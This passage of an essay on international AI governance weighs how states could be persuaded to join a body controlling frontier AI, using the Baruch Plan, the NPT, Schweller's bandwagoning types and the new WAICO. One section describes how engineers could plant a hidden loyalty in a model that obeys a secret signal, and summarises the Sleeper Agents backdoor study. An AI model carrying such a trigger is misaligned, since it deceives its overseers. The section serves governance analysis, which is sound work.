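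AI may make this bargain harder to reach. In Ikenberry's account, a leading state limits itself partly because it expects to grow weaker. A state that expected AI to make its lead permanent would have much less reason to limit itself. Its offer of restraint would be easiest to believe early on, while it was still unsure of winning.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) deals with the related problem of how a state with peaceful aims can convince others of them. Announcing them is not enough, because a hostile state would make the same announcement. Kydd's answer is a costly signal, a step that only a peaceful state would be willing to take. His examples include Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawal from Afghanistan and unilateral cuts in Soviet forces. A Soviet leader planning to dominate Europe would have wanted to keep those troops.

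A concession is evidence of peaceful intentions only if it would hurt a hostile state more than a peaceful one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leading power would gain 10 from persuading others to join its AI body. A peaceful leader would lose 3 by submitting to majority votes, because it would sometimes be outvoted. A leader that planned to dominate the body would lose 15, because being outvoted would ruin the plan. Only the peaceful leader would agree to majority votes, so other states could infer something about its intentions from its agreement. If either leader would lose only 2 by giving away computing time, both would offer it, and other states could learn nothing about their intentions from the gift.

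A signal can also be too risky to send. A peaceful state won't disarm completely to prove its good faith if it thinks its rival might attack. It has to find a step large enough that a hostile state wouldn't take it, but small enough that the peaceful state could still survive if its rival turns out to be hostile.

An AI body would need both the signals Kydd describes, which help others judge what a government wants now, and the institutions Ikenberry describes, which are supposed to restrain whoever governs next. Barack Obama's government negotiated the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Even if Obama was sincere, Iran needed some assurance about his successor.

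### Votes, vetoes, chips and exits

Voting rules are weak evidence of the leading power's intentions if it can count on winning. It risks little by giving every country one vote if most members depend on it for security or trade. Weighted votes can be just as safe for it. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, and since major decisions need 85%, it can block any of them. A rule under which the leader could lose on something it cared about, such as the choice of the project's director, would be stronger evidence. The other members would learn even more from seeing it lose such a vote and accept the result.

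A veto over new powers gives a weak state some protection if the body becomes threatening, but a veto over its own punishment lets a strong state break the rules without consequences. If the leading members gave up that second veto, it would be credible evidence of good intentions, provided that the other members were able and willing to vote against them. But a government that expected to be outvoted on everything might see the same reform as an attack.

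A leading power could also put some of the body's data centres in other countries, so that it would not be left with all the computing power if the body collapsed. This would do little to reassure other states if it kept the passwords or could disable the chips from home. A leading power with hostile intentions might happily pay for the buildings on those terms, but it would find it much harder to accept a system that required approval codes from several governments that often disagreed with it before any large training run could start.

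If the data centres are spread across countries, any host could seize the ones on its territory. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission had the same worry about nuclear plants and stockpiles. According to Wu, it proposed in 1947 that they be distributed so that no aggressor would gain a military advantage by seizing them. American advisers had estimated that a state that seized such plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, but a government that seized a data centre holding a finished AI model might be able to run the model the same day.

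A right to leave would reassure a state only if it would still have advanced AI of its own after leaving. The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, but if an AI treaty had the same rule, a country that had closed its AI laboratories ten years earlier could not rebuild them in that time. It might be more reassured if it could keep a copy of the body's latest model in a secure vault, to be opened only after the body had broken the treaty.

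The leading power's right to leave is a bigger problem. If it can withdraw and take most of the chips with it, its promises about voting bind it only until then. It could credibly signal peaceful intentions by accepting a longer notice period than anyone else, or by agreeing to leave the shared data centres behind. But either commitment would also make it harder to leave if someone else captured the body, so even a peaceful government might refuse.

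### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international authority. The offer is the closest historical parallel to a leading AI power asking other states to trust a body it had designed.

The plan began with a report completed in March 1946 by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who led a board of expert consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspectors could never reliably tell whether a nation's nuclear plants were for peaceful use, so they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run all dangerous plants. Any government found running such a plant would then be in breach, whatever its purpose. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) also describes how the Authority would spread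 its facilities among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would have all of them if the arrangement broke down.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority's control over dangerous work but left more of the mining to national and private operators. He also added a system of punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, though the Acheson and Lilienthal groups had unanimously opposed one. The Authority would license and inspect safer activities, do its own research and promote peaceful uses. Once the Authority was established, the United States would stop making bombs, destroy the ones it had and hand over what it knew.

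Lilienthal's consultants had wanted to leave the order of these steps to the negotiations, because they feared that a schedule would look like distrust. Acheson's committee insisted on including stages. One of its members, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up the bomb in a single step, they would be the weaker side.

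The Authority would therefore begin by surveying and taking control of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union. It would take over American bomb factories later, at an unspecified time. Acheson wrote in the letter accompanying the report that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when the Authority began work. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned where Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan, having given up very little.

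Bush had wanted the stages to be clear enough for other countries to believe in them. But when Soviet delegates asked when the bombs would be eliminated, the majority answered only that this would happen at a stage when the safeguards gave everyone security. In July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini. That month, Truman wrote to Baruch that they should not "throw away our gun" until they were sure the rest of the world couldn't arm.

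Baruch opposed the veto because he thought a violator might have bombs within three months to a year, which would leave no time for debate. Yet the United States had wanted a veto when governments founded the UN, because it would not let the Security Council send American troops to war without its consent. Under Baruch's proposal, it and the other permanent members would give up that protection in atomic matters. The United States would lose little by this because it could usually rely on a majority, which the Soviet Union could not. In a later UN debate, according to a New Zealand parliamentary paper, Soviet delegates charged that the plan would create an international trust dominated by the United States.

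Removing the veto might have made little difference. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the only real sanction against a serious violator would have been a threat of war. Governments could make that threat without the Security Council's permission, and a vote could not force a reluctant government to fight.

Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. He wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons first, with existing bombs destroyed within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would work out how to ensure compliance. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic inspections of declared plants but refused to let inspectors stay in the country permanently. The majority complained that the Soviets offered almost nothing on secret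 plants.

Neither proposal passes Kydd's test. The Americans promised to give up something very valuable, but only at an unknown date, and their early steps would have suited a hostile United States just as well as a peaceful one. Gromyko's offer revealed equally little about Soviet intentions, because only the Americans had bombs to destroy. A Soviet government that planned to build its own in secret would have welcomed a treaty that disarmed its rival and postponed inspection.

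By December Baruch wanted a decision, but according to Time's *Atomic Age*, most of the commission's twelve members opposed an immediate vote, and he made his first concession. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reported that the commission accepted the plan in principle on 20 December by ten votes to none, after a Canadian compromise on the wording. Poland abstained and Gromyko withdrew from the discussion.

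The commission approved its full report on 30 December, again by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). Gromyko objected that the report did not place the control system under the Security Council, in effect rewrote the UN Charter's rules on the veto, and did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step. The report went to the Security Council, where he could block it. Talks continued for almost three more years, but the US Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

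The vote somewhat supports the view that states judge an organisation by its leading members. Britain had restarted its own bomb programme and would have faced the same inspectors and loss of the veto as the Soviet Union, but it was an American ally and voted in favour. The evidence is limited, though, because British officials could expect the Soviet Union to stop the plan before Britain had to give anything up.

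### Was it the design or Stalin?

Some evidence suggests that the Soviet Union refused because the plan looked threatening. The plan would have let foreign inspectors into a secretive country and revealed its uranium deposits, while the United States kept its bombs. Wu concludes that American policymakers gave little thought to what the Soviet Union would accept. They may also have missed an opportunity in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control authority could take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans did not try to find out which cases those were.

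There is also good evidence that Stalin would have refused any plan. His bomb project accelerated after Hiroshima and produced a successful test in August 1949. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from his personal files, mostly from the last three months of 1946. The collection that contains them, Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. In November 1946 Molotov suggested adding an international control institute to the Soviet proposals, but he wanted to create it through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

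The commission's second report, in September 1947, provides a partial test of the two readings. The commission tried to protect states from the Authority by limiting what inspectors could do, requiring warrants or special consent for some searches, and leaving the location of dangerous stockpiles to the treaty. If the Authority's powers had been the main problem, these changes should have softened Soviet opposition, but they did not. This supports the view that Stalin was unwilling. But the report still set no date for destroying American bombs and kept the removal of the veto, which were Gromyko's most consistent complaints. No one offered Stalin a plan in which the United States gave up something valuable at the start.

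Such a plan would have been difficult to write. Wu cites a historian and former State Department official who thought American forces had shrunk so much by January 1947 that Soviet acceptance of Baruch's terms would have left the United States "naked". The Americans would have struggled to find a concession that reassured Stalin without endangering themselves.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. They also think that by the middle of 1946 the American government had lost hope of an agreement and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda. If so, Soviet suspicions of the offer were partly correct. Stalin seems very unlikely to have accepted Baruch's version, and fairly unlikely to have accepted a better one. But refusing a better one would have revealed more about his intentions. Because Baruch had attacked the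 veto, Gromyko could defend the UN Charter and never had to say whether his government would give up the bomb on fair terms.

A single case from 1946 can't show how governments would respond to an AI body. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the two superpowers knew less about each other than today's great powers do, and that their interests were more completely opposed. These differences might make agreement easier now, but they also think it is harder to verify what a rival is doing with AI than with nuclear weapons.

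### Whose instructions would the AI follow?

Negotiators on atomic energy could assume that a nuclear plant would work for whoever occupied it, so Acheson and Lilienthal's group could hope to reassure governments by spreading the plants among several countries. But an AI system in Switzerland might secretly follow instructions from someone in California or Beijing, and the Swiss guarding it would have no way of knowing.

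An AI system's behaviour emerges from training, which sets billions of numerical values called weights, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains that nobody can reliably tell from these weights why a system made a particular choice or how it would behave in unfamiliar conditions. A few engineers who controlled part of the training might therefore be able to give the system a hidden loyalty to their own government. It could follow the council's instructions for years and then obey someone else when it received a secret signal.

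Researchers have shown on a small scale that such hidden behaviour is possible. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained language models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Some of the same researchers later detected it from activity inside the models, but they had an advantage that inspectors from a suspicious government would lack, because they had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for.

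This would undermine many of the reassurances that Ikenberry and Kydd describe. A leading power that secretly controlled the system could give up its veto, accept losing votes and put half the data centres abroad while sacrificing little. An honest leading power could make the same concessions and still be unable to prove that it had no such control. The system might also not reliably obey anyone, in which case a government could be right about every other member's intentions and still misjudge the danger.

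Members could reduce the problem by having engineers from rival states check the training data and code together, or by repeating parts of the training on their own computers and comparing the results. Both checks would require the leading power to reveal secrets it would probably want to keep, so its consent might be credible evidence of good intentions. But the checks would be expensive and would give every participant a better chance of stealing the model. An inspectorate would largely avoid the problem because it would have no frontier AI of its own, although a smaller version would remain if inspectors used a member's AI to decide whose data centres to search.

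## Would a share of the benefits bring states in and keep them in?

A government could distrust an AI body and still want what the body produces. If frontier AI led to new medicines or much faster economic growth, a state that couldn't build such systems might accept foreign inspectors and a weak vote in exchange for a share of the benefits. The success of that offer depends on how readily states side with a stronger power for gain and whether they believe the gains will continue.

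### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Walt studied only threatened states, and Schweller explains why this matters with a comparison borrowed from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers. Nearly everyone in a burning house runs for the exit, so watching them reveals little about where they would go on an ordinary day. Walt's samples also leave out the states that pose the threat.

To include them, Schweller describes a state's interest with two quantities: x is how much it will sacrifice to gain more of what it values, and y is how much it will sacrifice to keep what it already has. A status quo state, which mainly wants to protect its position, has a negative x − y, and a revisionist state, which mainly wants to improve its position, has a positive one. He names four types of state after animals. The table below uses invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, and its last column applies his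 types to an AI body.

| Type | x | y | x − y | What Schweller expects | Likely response to an AI body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 9 | −7 | Balances against aggressors, or leaves the job to others | Helps to run a body that protects its position, and resists one that threatens it |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | −1 | Appeases, follows the trend or keeps its distance | Signs under pressure, or delays and hopes the problem goes away |
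| Jackal | 8 | 7 | 1 | Follows a stronger power to share the gains at little risk | Joins whichever side offers most |
| Wolf | 10 | 2 | 8 | Takes great risks to expand | Races to build its own frontier AI, or tries to take over the body |

x − y alone isn't enough to identify a state's type. A state with an x of 8 and a y of 9 would score −1, like the lamb, but would fight hard to keep what it had.

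The weak states that Schweller calls lambs are not always small. His examples from the 1930s include France as well as Austria and Czechoslovakia, because he counts a country as weak if its society is badly divided. Some lambs keep their distance from a dangerous power, hoping it will attack them last. By then it may have exhausted itself, quarrelled with its partners, provoked stronger states or changed its government. A state might put off joining an AI body for similar reasons, expecting the members to fall out over costs or the next American president to abandon the project.

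These types are hard to apply in advance. Schweller admits that "status quo" and "revisionist" are hard to measure. An observer who calls a state a jackal because it joined for gain can't also use that label to explain why it joined. The explanation would need separate evidence of x and y, such as how much a government spends on AI or what it has demanded in earlier negotiations.

Schweller counts a state as revisionist only if it is willing to use military force, so Kenya would not become a jackal by signing an agreement to get computing time. He allows that status quo states, his lions and lambs, may seek gains peacefully, so an offer of benefits could attract them as well. A country that is content with its borders can also be very unhappy about who owns the world's AI.

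### Four kinds of bandwagoning

In jackal bandwagoning, a state follows a rising power to share in what that power seizes. The leader may not need the follower's help and may reward it just for staying out of the opposing coalition, as Hitler did when he gave Hungary parts of Czechoslovakia. A leading AI power could offer a chipmaking country access to its best models if that country stopped supplying a rival. Schweller notes that a jackal may also want the gains so that it can resist the leader later, which is partly why Stalin made a deal with Hitler. A member of an AI body could use its share to train the engineers it would need after leaving.

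States sometimes join a war once its outcome is clear. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February 1945, because the Allies had decided to exclude from the UN's founding conference any country that had not entered the war by 1 March. An AI body could set a similar deadline for becoming a founding member. It would probably collect many signatures that way, but they would reveal little about how the signatories felt about the body, just as Turkey's declaration revealed little about how it felt towards either side.

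States can also join a side because they expect it to succeed. Schweller argues that many poorer countries turned to communism during the Cold War because they thought it would make them prosperous, and that the launch of Sputnik won over more of them than Soviet military pressure could have. A joint developer that cured a common cancer might attract more governments than any subsidy. But this support depends on continued success, so a serious accident or a better system from a rival could end it.

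The domino effect begins with an outside event and spreads through close links between countries. In 1994, Schweller thought Israel's agreement with the Palestine Liberation Organization was having this effect on Jordan, Syria and Lebanon. Jordan made peace with Israel that year, but Syria and Lebanon did not. Countries that share a trade bloc or a cloud provider might similarly follow one another into an AI body, though some might stay out.

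### What Louis XIV and Napoleon bought

Much of Schweller's evidence on rewards comes from France. Before attacking the Dutch Republic in 1672, Louis XIV made offers to nearly all the powers that had previously opposed him. Charles II of England agreed to join the attack in return for £225,000 a year and land around the Scheldt estuary. Sweden changed sides, the Austrian emperor Leopold I promised to stay neutral, and Louis offered subsidies to several German princes.

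Louis's allies were less reliable once the fighting began. Leopold joined the war against France in 1673. Two of Louis's German allies, Münster and Cologne, made peace with the Dutch in 1674, as did England after Parliament refused to pay for more fighting. Louis still won favourable terms in 1679. His money had kept a coalition from forming before the war, but it could not keep most of his partners on his side once French victories alarmed them and the war became expensive.

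Napoleon attracted allies mainly by offering them land. In 1805 he promised to increase the power of Bavaria's ruling family in return for 20,000 troops. He also enlarged Baden, Württemberg and Hesse-Darmstadt by giving them land from tiny neighbouring states, and all four joined his Confederation of the Rhine. After defeating Russia in 1807, he offered Tsar Alexander I new territory and freedom to act in Finland, and Alexander became his ally against Britain.

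Napoleon treated Prussia differently. Prussia lost a third of its territory and nearly half its people, and French garrisons stayed until it paid an indemnity of no fixed amount. In 1813 Prussia and Austria joined Britain and Russia in the coalition that defeated him. Schweller argues that this coalition would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his allies and neutral countries. An AI body could make a similar mistake by cutting off a loyal member during an unrelated dispute, because the other members would see that loyalty had not protected that member.

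Bavaria is a better test of whether rewards keep a state loyal, because Napoleon had been generous to it. It lost most of the army it sent to Russia with him in 1812, and it changed sides in October 1813, after Austria guaranteed its independence and promised compensation for any land it returned. Napoleon's past gifts did little to keep Bavaria loyal once another power would let it retain their value.

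A state that is disappointed with its share can turn against its partners, as Italy did. It entered the First World War in 1915 to gain Austrian territory, but its allies gave it less than they had promised. Anger about this helped Mussolini gain power, and he sided with Germany in the Second World War.

These cases all show that rewards can attract states, but they are less useful for estimating how often this happens, because Schweller did not count the offers that states refused. The rewards were also largely land taken from others, so rewarding some states meant harming others. An AI body could produce new wealth, which might make it less frightening than Napoleon even if it were just as powerful.

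### Did aid buy allies in the Cold War?

Walt studied American and Soviet aid to the Middle East to test whether states choose allies to obtain economic or military aid. Schweller reports that Walt concluded aid by itself had relatively little effect on alignment. Walt thought aid usually resulted from an alliance, because governments took weapons from a superpower with which they already shared an enemy. Egypt received huge quantities of Soviet arms, but in 1972 it expelled thousands of Soviet advisers and then moved towards the United States.

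This is a good reason to doubt that sharing benefits would be enough to keep states loyal to an AI body. But Egypt could turn to another superpower, whereas members of a global joint developer would have no other source of frontier AI. Walt thought suppliers gained more leverage from aid when they had a monopoly on something the recipient badly needed. Frontier AI might also be worth far more to a country than tanks or grain were to Egypt.

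Walt and Schweller disagree less than they seem to. Walt found that aid rarely changes the alignment of threatened states, while Schweller found that rewards attract states that have little to fear. If both are right, benefits would do most to attract governments that see the body as fairly harmless, and least to attract rivals of its leading members.

### The nuclear bargain

The NPT, in force since 1970, is the closest modern precedent for rewarding states that give up a dangerous technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Members that can help are expected to consider the needs of developing countries, but the treaty doesn't specify how much help they should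 give.

The IAEA provides some of this help through its technical cooperation programme, which covers medicine and farming as well as nuclear power. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) compared records of IAEA projects with records of which states were pursuing nuclear weapons, covering many countries over several decades. After allowing for other likely causes, it found that states were more likely to have weapons programmes if they received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing reactor fuel.

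The result doesn't prove that the aid caused the programmes, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for this kind of help. Few countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can also strongly affect the result. Nicholas Miller, however, found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

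The association is worrying for an AI body even if its cause is uncertain. An AI body would have more trouble than the IAEA separating safe help from dangerous help. The IAEA can distinguish a cancer clinic from a reprocessing plant, but the chips that run a hospital's AI could also help train a frontier model if a government collected enough of them.

The history of Article IV also shows how the value of a promised benefit can change. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of sensitive technology even to NPT members. Many developing countries complained that this broke the bargain. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from one of its main restrictions. India could then buy reactors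 and fuel that other states had been told were a reward for joining.

Nearly every country has remained in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but this is weak evidence that access to civilian nuclear technology kept them there. Most members had little prospect of building a bomb, some had American protection, and all benefited when their neighbours did not get one.

### What could an AI body share?

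*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues (2025), distinguishes between sharing the money that AI earns, the resources needed to develop it, and access to finished systems. Current proposals cover all three. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous. The UN's advisory body on AI, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a global fund to help countries that lack computing power, data and models. The Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems.

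Few of these plans require a state to give up anything in return. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) comes closer to the nuclear bargain. It proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and cooperate to stop non-members from undermining the rules.

The benefits a body could offer would depend on its design. An inspectorate would have no frontier AI to give away, so it would need money or technology from its members to offer instead. A joint developer could share its own systems. An enforcing coalition could offer its members' chips and models to states that obeyed its limits.

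The form the benefits take would affect how much a state could rely on them and how well it could later manage without the body.

| What the state receives | Could the body take it back? | Would it help the state build its own frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It could stop future payments, but not recover money already spent. | Only if someone would sell the state enough chips. |
| Access to models over the internet | Yes, within minutes. | A little, because engineers could train smaller models on the answers. |
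| Computing time in the body's data centres | Yes, within minutes. | Somewhat, through the experience its engineers would gain. |
| Chips on its own territory | Only if the body could disable them remotely. | Yes, until newer chips made them obsolete. |
| A copy of the model | No. | Yes, more than anything else in the table. |

A cautious government would want chips or a copy of the model, because it could keep them after a quarrel with the body. But having them would make it easier for the government to leave, and criminals or a hostile government could get hold of a copied model. The body would therefore prefer to offer access to the model over the internet, which is the easiest benefit to withdraw.

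### China's offer

China is already recruiting states with the promise of wider access to AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai. Ten were African and 12 Asian, and Russia and Brazil also signed, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Vietnam, Iran and others followed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that by 9 November there were 38 founding members and China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

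WAICO appeals to states partly because it requires so little of them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, written shortly before the signing, compared its planned design with 14 other AI agreements and organisations. Among the four open to any state, WAICO leaned furthest towards sovereignty, development and openness and away from rights and safety. WAICO has also gained some approval from the UN. Guterres attended the conference that followed the signing and said every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

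The benefits of joining WAICO are still vague. Signing did not guarantee Cameroon any money, computing power or technology, according to Africtelegraph's *Le Cameroun rejoint la WAICO, nouvelle organisation mondiale de l'IA*. In July the organisation's budget, decision-making bodies and membership contributions were still unsettled. It also covers only civilian AI, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

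Governments have nevertheless given reasons that sound like bandwagoning for profit. Mail.ru reported that Kazakhstan wanted to narrow its technological gap. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko hoped to promote Russian AI in foreign markets, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that an Iranian official called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models at a meeting in Beijing. He also criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", which suggests that Iran saw WAICO partly as a way to counter the United States. Russia may have had the same motive.

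WAICO is therefore a weak test of whether benefits could bring states into a body that controlled frontier AI. Its members keep their laboratories and can still use American models, so even a small chance of a small benefit might be reason enough to sign. Even so, only about a fifth of the UN's 193 members had signed by November. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* noted that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also missing from the list of those 29 in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*. The two Gulf states can afford large numbers of American chips, so they may have felt less need for China's help.

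A more definite offer might have attracted more countries. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank had $100 billion in authorised capital and 57 founding members. But Western governments were also on better terms with China in 2015, and the bank did not concern a technology they considered vital to their security.

China has kept trying to recruit members for WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported that China's ambassador in Washington had invited the United States to join, and described the organisation as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* reported that China also invited the European Commission, but that the EU had already joined Pax Silica.

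### When would joining be worth it?

A body that controlled frontier AI would ask much more of states than WAICO does. In a simple model of what it would have to offer, let V be the total benefit the body produces, s a state's share of it, r the chance that the state keeps receiving that share, and A the value to the state of the autonomy it gives up. Joining is worth r × s × V − A, and the state joins if this is more than O, the value to it of staying out.

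Suppose V is 100, the state's share is 5%, the chance of continued payment is 0.8 and the lost autonomy is valued at 2. The expected payment is 4, so joining is worth a net 2. The table shows how this net value changes with the chance or the share.

| Share | Chance that payment continues | Value of joining | Joins if O is 1? | Joins if O is 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | No |
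| 12% | 0.5 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

With a 5% share, the state whose outside option is worth 1 would join only if the chance of payment were above 0.6. The state whose outside option is worth 3 would not join even if payment were certain, because joining would then be worth exactly 3, the same as staying out. It would need a larger share or a body that interfered less.

The body could give 12% of the benefits to at most eight states. If 38 members divided the benefits equally, each would get about 2.6%, and at a chance of 0.8, joining would then be worth only about 0.1. This limit is much stricter for computing time, which two members can't use at once, than for knowledge such as the design of a new drug, which every member can use.

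The states with the best alternatives to joining would have to be offered the largest share of the benefits. The body would also need these states most, because they could build frontier AI without it. Lesotho has signed the WAICO agreement, but its membership of a control body would do little to prevent a race to build frontier AI.

The body could also press states to join by making it worse to stay out, for example by stopping chip sales to non-members. But Schweller expects an unwilling ally to desert at the first opportunity, so states that joined under this pressure might not stay.

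### Why would the body keep paying?

Joining could weaken the state's bargaining position. Suppose its outside option was worth 1 because it had a modest AI laboratory, which it closed when it joined. Its outside option might then fall to 0, and it would do better to stay as long as it received more than 2, the value of the autonomy it gave up. The body could cut the payment from 5 to 2.1, and the state would still have no reason to leave.

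A government that foresaw this cut would value joining at 0.1, less than the 1 it could have had by itself. It would refuse, even though the original offer would have left it better off. James Fearon described this kind of commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both, because one will be stronger later and nothing will force it to keep its word. The problem would remain even if the body's founders convincingly signaled that they were sincere, because they can't bind whoever controls the payments in 20 years.

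Governments have cut off supplies and aid that other countries relied on. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to India's Tarapur nuclear plant for 30 years. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that ended those supplies because India would not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. In 2025 the United States cancelled more than 80% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, within two months of a change of president.

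Frontier AI could make the world so rich that sharing the benefits would cost almost nothing. If V rose from 100 to 1,000, a 0.5% share would be worth as much as a 5% share was before. But greater wealth wouldn't guarantee that states shared it. In 1970 the UN set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of their national income in aid, and in 2024 the main donors gave about half that.

Founders could make their promise to share benefits more believable by placing some of those benefits beyond their own control. The IAEA has done this with nuclear fuel by holding a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. A country can buy from it if it loses its normal supply for political reasons and meets the agency's conditions. An AI body could similarly pay for data centres in neutral countries and let an independent board decide who could use them. But unlike stored uranium, chips and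 models go out of date within a few years, so the reserve would soon depend on new supplies from the same powers it was meant to protect against.

The recipients could also control the budget. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that lenders trusted the English crown more after 1688 because Parliament, which represented many wealthy people, could stop it from defaulting. Government borrowing rose from about £1 million to about £17 million in nine years. Other economic historians doubt that the reform explains so much, partly because interest rates took decades to fall. Members of an AI body would need more than a vote on its budget. Parliament could withhold taxes from the king, but a member that supplied nothing the body needed would have little to withhold. Such members would have to act together or find an ally that made chips.

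Competing suppliers may protect recipient states better than a single supplier would. After the United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur nuclear plant, France agreed in 1982 to supply it instead. As long as the United States and China both want partners, a country let down by one can approach the other, which gives both a reason to keep their promises. A global joint developer would end that competition if both powers belonged to it. A government that wanted chips on its own territory or a guaranteed share of the benefits would do better to insist on them before the body had a monopoly.

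## How much would the body's power to attack matter?

A guaranteed supply of chips would not reassure a government much if the body could switch them off, hack them or bomb the building they were in. The body's founders would probably answer that somebody has to be able to stop a state from building dangerous AI. Both concerns could be sincere, and the same power could make members feel safe while frightening states outside the body.

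Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950, and Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained when it is worst. The other states respond by protecting themselves, which alarms the first state. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) calls this the "spiral model" and stresses that it can draw in states that want only security.

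### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. To judge this, he suggested asking how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack it. The second is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. This is easy with a fortress, which can't invade anyone, but harder with tanks, which can defend a border or cross it.

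Some invented numbers show how the two interact. Suppose it takes 50 cents of defence to cancel out a dollar of attacking power. If two rivals each spend $100, both are safe, because each needs only $50. If it takes two dollars instead, a state whose rival has spent $100 must spend $200 to be safe. If its new forces could also attack, the rival must then spend $400, and so on. But if the $200 went on fortresses, the rival would face no new threat and would not need to spend more.

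The two variables produce four possible worlds. The last column of the table applies them to an AI body.

| Which has the advantage? | Can others tell attack from defence? | What Jervis expected | Which body might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | The most dangerous world. Even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first. | A joint developer whose AI can break into most networks, or an enforcing coalition that relies on air strikes |
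| Defence | No | States alarm one another, but they can all be safe at the same time. | A joint developer, once other states have secured their networks |
| Attack | Yes | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and aggressors give some warning, but aggression can still succeed. | An enforcing coalition that relies on remote off-switches in chips |
| Defence | Yes | The safest world. | An inspectorate |

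An inspectorate is the safest kind of body for a state to join because the state can expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002 and 2009. But another state could use what the inspectors learn to plan an attack. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to prepare the attack. A state that feared the same of an AI inspectorate would see it as part of the coalition that would enforce the rules.

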